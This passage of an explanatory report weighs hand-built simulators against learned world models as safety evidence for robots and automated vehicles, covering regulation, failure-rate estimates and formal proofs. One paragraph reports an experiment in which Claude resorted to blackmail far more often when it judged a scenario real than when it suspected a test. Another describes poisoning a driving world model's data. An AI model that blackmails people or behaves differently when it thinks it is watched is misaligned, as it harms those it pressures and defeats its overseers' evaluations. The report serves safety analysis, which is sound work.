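| Trace an error | Engineers can test parts separately and change one rule at a time | Researchers can sometimes narrow it down to a stage of the network | Hand-built |

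Hand-built simulators have a smaller advantage when they are closed commercial programs or large systems with many interacting settings. The advantage is also smaller for human behaviour, because an auditor who has read every rule for a scripted pedestrian still needs recordings of real pedestrians to compare it with.

In practice, learned and hand-built models differ most in how easily engineers can trace an error to its cause. An engineer may fix a learned model's wrong stopping distance by adding new recordings and never find out that water caused the error.

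## What does this imply for safety?

How much a world model's errors matter depends on what developers use it to show. They use simulation to support four kinds of safety claim: that a policy has a particular fault, that one policy is safer than another, that a policy fails at a given rate, and that a particular failure cannot happen.

| Claim | What a hand-built simulator needs | What a learned world model needs |
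|---|---|---|
| The policy has this fault | Nothing in advance, if engineers can reproduce the fault in reality | The same |
| Policy A is safer than policy B | Omissions that affect both policies about equally | Recordings that cover both policies' actions about equally well |
| The policy fails at this rate | Realistic frequencies for each cause, and a match with paired real trials | A match with paired real trials, including the rate of rare outcomes |
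| This failure cannot happen | Rules that hold, or err on the safe side, in every situation the claim covers | A proven limit on prediction error in every situation the claim covers |

Finding faults is the least demanding use of a world model, because engineers can check each fault outside the model, as Google DeepMind's team did with the unsafe robot behaviour it found in Veo. A false alarm wastes one test. But a search that finds no faults is weak evidence of safety, and learned models can hide failures by making an impossible task look possible. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTrustBench*, gave seven video models instructions that contradicted the starting image, for example by naming an object that wasn't there. Some models appeared to complete the task anyway by adding the object or changing the scene. These models follow written instructions instead of robot actions, but if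 a model used to evaluate robots had the same defect, it would show a robot successfully picking up a cup that doesn't exist.

A model with large errors can still rank two policies correctly if the errors affect both about equally, which helps explain why learned and hand-built models have both ranked current robot policies so well. The ranking is less reliable when errors favour one policy, as scripted traffic in nuPlan apparently favoured rule-based planners. Developers should also avoid ranking a policy in the model where it trained, since it may have learned to exploit that model's errors. Even a correct ranking doesn't establish that the higher-ranked policy is safe.

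### Estimating how often a policy fails

When failures are rare, missed failures and false alarms can distort a predicted failure rate much more than a predicted success rate. Suppose a car really fails on one trip in 10,000, and the model misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of successful trips. It then predicts about 11 failures in 10,000 trips, and ten of them are false alarms. If the model instead omits the main cause of failure, its estimate may be far too low, and simulating more trips will make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

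Real trials can correct the simulator's estimate of the failure rate. Suppose a robot fails in 5% of 10,000 simulated runs, and engineers repeat 200 randomly chosen runs on the real robot. In eight of them only the real robot fails, and in two only the simulated one does. The estimated real failure rate is therefore about 8%, 3 percentage points above the simulated rate, with a standard error of 1.6 points. Engineers would need about 290 real trials to get the same precision without the simulator. The 10,000 simulated runs therefore replace only about 90 real trials, which is still useful.

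All these claims also assume that a policy behaves the same way in simulation as it does outside. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) cites evidence from text-based agents that this may not hold. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of cases when it concluded the scenario was real, and in 6.5% when it thought it was being tested. Tran suggests that an agent with a good internal world model might be even better at recognising a test.

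### What vehicle regulators ask for

Vehicle regulators already accept simulation as evidence. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes detailed rules for virtual testing. These rules follow a credibility framework that experts at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) developed. A manufacturer has to show what its simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces reference data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether the simulation suits the vehicle's driving conditions. The assessment sets the limits within which the manufacturer may use the simulation.

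The manufacturer sets out its evidence in a "simulation handbook". It must justify its modelling assumptions, estimate numerical errors, identify the most influential parameters and describe the data it used for validation. It must also estimate how far uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure could change the results, and add safety margins where needed. For structural uncertainty, the regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches. The approval authority must assess the documents, but physical tests of the simulation are optional.

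These rules don't mention learned simulators, and some of them fit such models badly. The regulation defines a model parameter as a value that people can't observe directly and must infer from data. Read literally, this definition covers every weight in a neural network. A manufacturer using a model like Hansen and Wang's would have to find the most critical of the model's 350 million weights and describe their uncertainty, although a single weight usually has no meaning on its own.

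Another rule requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulation performs the same way outside the tested range. The laws of motion can help justify this extrapolation for a hand-built vehicle model, but not for a network.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026. It made it possible to approve unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking, but did not change the rules for virtual testing. A UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, also on EUR-Lex, has its own annex on the credibility of virtual tests.

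### The new UN rules

In June 2026, a UNECE forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, under a 1958 treaty, manufacturers can sell an autonomous vehicle made in one member country in the others without further controls. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to that treaty, so they voted on a parallel text under a 1998 agreement. *ADS* (2026), from the vehicle-rules tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, lists 24 June as the date that text was adopted.

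Draft UN Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 treaty, is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both versions rely less on fixed tests with pass marks than on a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough), a safety management system, and monitoring on the road. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a late amendment that requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.

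According to Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft also requires manufacturers to document assumptions and numerical errors and to explain any differences between simulated and real results. It sets no minimum level of realism, but quality must be in proportion to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and so has an interest in the rules. A proposed explanatory note on GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests virtually, as long as the tests stay within what the toolchain can do.

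None of these accounts of the UN rules describes separate requirements for learned simulators. Oefinger and colleagues, who proposed the admissibility ladder for learned models, conclude that every existing validation procedure assumes a physics-based simulator. They add that the latest standards document they found mentions world models as an emerging technology but sets no conditions for accepting their results. More guidance may come from a UNECE group on AI, which plans to submit a reference document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Another group is discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations but hasn't yet settled the questions of credibility levels and safety margins.

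Until then, the duty to identify limitations will be harder to meet for a learned model than for a hand-built one. An engineer can write that a physics engine omits standing water, but a learned model's limits depend on its data. Oefinger and colleagues report that there is not yet a method that works across different types of robot for defining the range of inputs covered by a model's training and reliably detecting inputs outside it.

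One suggested tool is conformal prediction. A developer measures the model's error on, say, 99 new cases and uses the 90th smallest error as a limit. If the next case comes from the same mix of situations, its error has at least a 90% chance of falling within that limit, regardless of how the network works inside. But the guarantee fails if a new policy takes the car into situations unlike those 99.

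Military rules have a similar gap. Tran notes that the US Defense Department's manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems requires tests under adversarial conditions but doesn't cover whether the simulated world a system trained in was trustworthy.

### Proofs about a world model

Simulated runs can't show that a failure is impossible, because the next run might fail. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose using proofs instead. Their approach combines a world model, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification in the world model. The proof can put an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

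The specification for the braking vehicle might be "never hit the wall". If the world model guarantees a speed of at most 10 m/s and a friction coefficient of at least 0.1, the vehicle always stops within 51 m. A controller that starts braking at least 51 m from the wall therefore meets the specification on every floor the model allows.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how people build and verify them:

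| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit world model |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that humans have made |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps made with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of fundamental physical laws |
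| 5 | No reliance on a world model, because the specification covers all possible worlds |

A video world model belongs at Level 1. A hand-built simulator could approach Level 3 if experts audited all of it and it predicted probabilities instead of a single outcome. This scale ranks models higher if people can read them, which makes sense because readable models make errors easier to trace. But experts can approve every rule in a braking simulator without noticing that it has no rule for water.

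Critics object that a proof holds only for the model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, and that many of the most serious AI threats involve systems too complex to model or measure in enough detail.

A small modelling error can greatly weaken a safety guarantee. Suppose a proof limits the probability of a crash in the model to δ, and at each step the model's probabilities differ from the real ones by at most ε. By the reasoning behind the simulation lemma, the real probability of a crash over T steps is at most δ + Tε. If δ is one in a million, ε is 0.001 and T is 100, the guarantee weakens to about one in ten. To keep it near two in a million, ε would have to be at most one in a hundred million, and nobody can measure the error of a kitchen or street simulator that precisely.

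Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't need exact probabilities. It can specify a range of possible outcomes, and the proof then holds as long as the actual outcome falls within that range. The braking proof, for example, works for any friction coefficient above 0.1. Because this assumption is written down, engineers can also have the vehicle monitor its own deceleration and slow down or stop if the floor is slipperier than the proof assumed. However, a vehicle that detects ice only when it brakes for the wall may have no safe action left.

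Since 2024, supporters have obtained funding and some theoretical results. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed around this approach. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues study what to do when nobody knows which world model is right. Their method keeps many candidate theories and updates the probability of each as data arrives. It blocks an action if a plausible theory predicts too high a chance of harm. They prove that, under certain conditions, this gives an upper limit on the real probability of harm. They tested versions of the idea on a small problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options.

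One of those conditions is that the true theory is among the candidates. If every candidate assumes a dry floor and the floor is wet, even the most cautious one will underestimate the stopping distance.

Researchers have also begun to use world models to verify controllers. Oefinger and colleagues describe work by Geng and colleagues that uses reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system could reach from a set of starting states and checks whether any are unsafe. Their world model is deterministic (it predicts one outcome for each action), so the method doesn't directly cover video models that sample from many possible futures.

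### Using one kind to check the other

Hand-built and learned models tend to make different errors, so developers could use both. Suppose there are 100 hazards and each model misses ten. If their misses are independent, the second model misses 10% of the ten hazards that the first one missed, so one goes undetected. If the second model misses half of those ten, five go undetected.

Developers can't tell from the results of the two checks which of these is true. They could try to estimate the total number of hazards the way ecologists often estimate an animal population, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. But this method assumes that the two models' misses are independent, which is what the developers need to test. With five shared misses, each model finds 90 hazards and 85 appear on both lists. The usual estimate of the total is 90 × 90 / 85, or about 95.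 The two lists together already contain 95 different hazards, so the developers would conclude that they had found essentially everything, although five remain.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption for software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and ran a million tests on each.

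Twenty-three of the versions were each right in more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. In two tests, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson concluded that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

A physics engine and a video model differ more than two programs written from the same specification do, so they may share fewer failures, but they can still fail for common reasons. The same engineers may choose the test scenarios for both, and the same automatic judge may score the results. The learned model may also have trained on the simulator's output and picked up its errors, as happened with the climate models that reproduced SHiELD's excess of hot days. If nobody thought about wet floors, the simulator may have no variable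 for them, and the company may not have installed a sensor to record them.

A physics engine can still catch many errors in generated video. *RoboWM-Bench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a video model an image of a scene and a task, and the model generates a video of a robot or a human hand doing the task. Software converts the movements into robot actions and runs them in a simulated copy of the scene. If the video showed an object moving without a proper grasp, the simulated robot is likely to fail. Wan 2.6 did best among the models without extra training on robot data, but when the simulated robot followed its robot videos, it closed a drawer in only 50% of attempts and never managed to put an object in one. Extra training on manipulation data raised Cosmos's success rate from 0% to 90% for closing a drawer, but only to 20% for putting an object in it.

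The researchers also checked the physics engine by repeating the same movements on a real robot. All 70 real successes and all 70 real failures came out the same way in simulation. With only 70 failures tested, the engine could still miss up to about 4% of failures of this kind (at 95% confidence). The checks covered seven tasks, such as pushing an object and closing a drawer. They didn't include pouring water or folding a towel, which are also in the benchmark and are harder for physics engines to simulate.

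When a replay fails, the fault may lie in the video, in the conversion to robot actions or in the physics engine. For example, if two blocks are glued together and the video correctly shows them rising together, the replay will still fail in a simulator that doesn't model the glue, because the lower block will stay on the table.

A separate model also gives some protection against tampering. In an attack Tran describes, researchers altered a driving world model's input data to add or remove vehicles or shift lanes. Evaluators judged the attack successful in up to 55% of videos, which still looked normal. Training on the corrupted videos worsened driving plans by about 20%. A physics-based simulator wouldn't share this fault unless it used the same corrupted data.

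Developers can get the most from two models by considering a real test wherever the models disagree. If a simulator predicts a stop in 7.3 m and a learned model predicts a 2% chance of a 51 m stop, a few tests on different floors may reveal that water causes the longer stop. When the models agree, developers still need some randomly chosen real tests to find errors that both models share.

### Learning from vehicles and robots in use

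Vehicles and robots in everyday use run into conditions that nobody listed or recorded. The EU regulation published on EUR-Lex requires manufacturers to notify authorities without delay of crashes that happen while the automated system is driving and cause serious damage or injuries needing medical attention. They have a month to report certain other events, such as the system driving outside its permitted conditions. Each year they must also show that the vehicle's performance on the road is consistent with its pre-launch assessment.

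The regulation also counts emergency manoeuvres that prevent a collision as safety-related events. Near misses usually happen more often than crashes, so they can expose a missing cause sooner. If a manufacturer changes the system to fix a significant new safety problem, it must describe any scenario it hadn't anticipated. This is the closest the regulation comes to requiring a list of what the simulations left out.

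The new UN rules also require continuous monitoring and a data recorder in each vehicle, according to UN News. Manufacturers could use these records to check their world models. After every hard stop or near miss, they could give both kinds of model the situation just before it and compare the predictions with what happened. A stop that took far longer than predicted would be worth investigating even if nobody was hurt. But the recorder has to capture the cause too, because camera images and speed alone may show that a stop was unusually long without showing whether water, worn tyres or a brake fault was responsible.

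Tran expects that regulation may rely more on monitoring, recalls and liability if tests before launch work less well for world models. Waymo's recalls after its cars drove into floodwater and construction zones show that this approach can lead to quick repairs, but the public bears some of the risk of finding the fault. Sharing reports would reduce that risk, since one company's accident could reveal a gap in another company's simulator. Under the EU's reporting rules, authorities share the annual reports with one another and the Commission, but nobody has to pass new scenarios on to other manufacturers.
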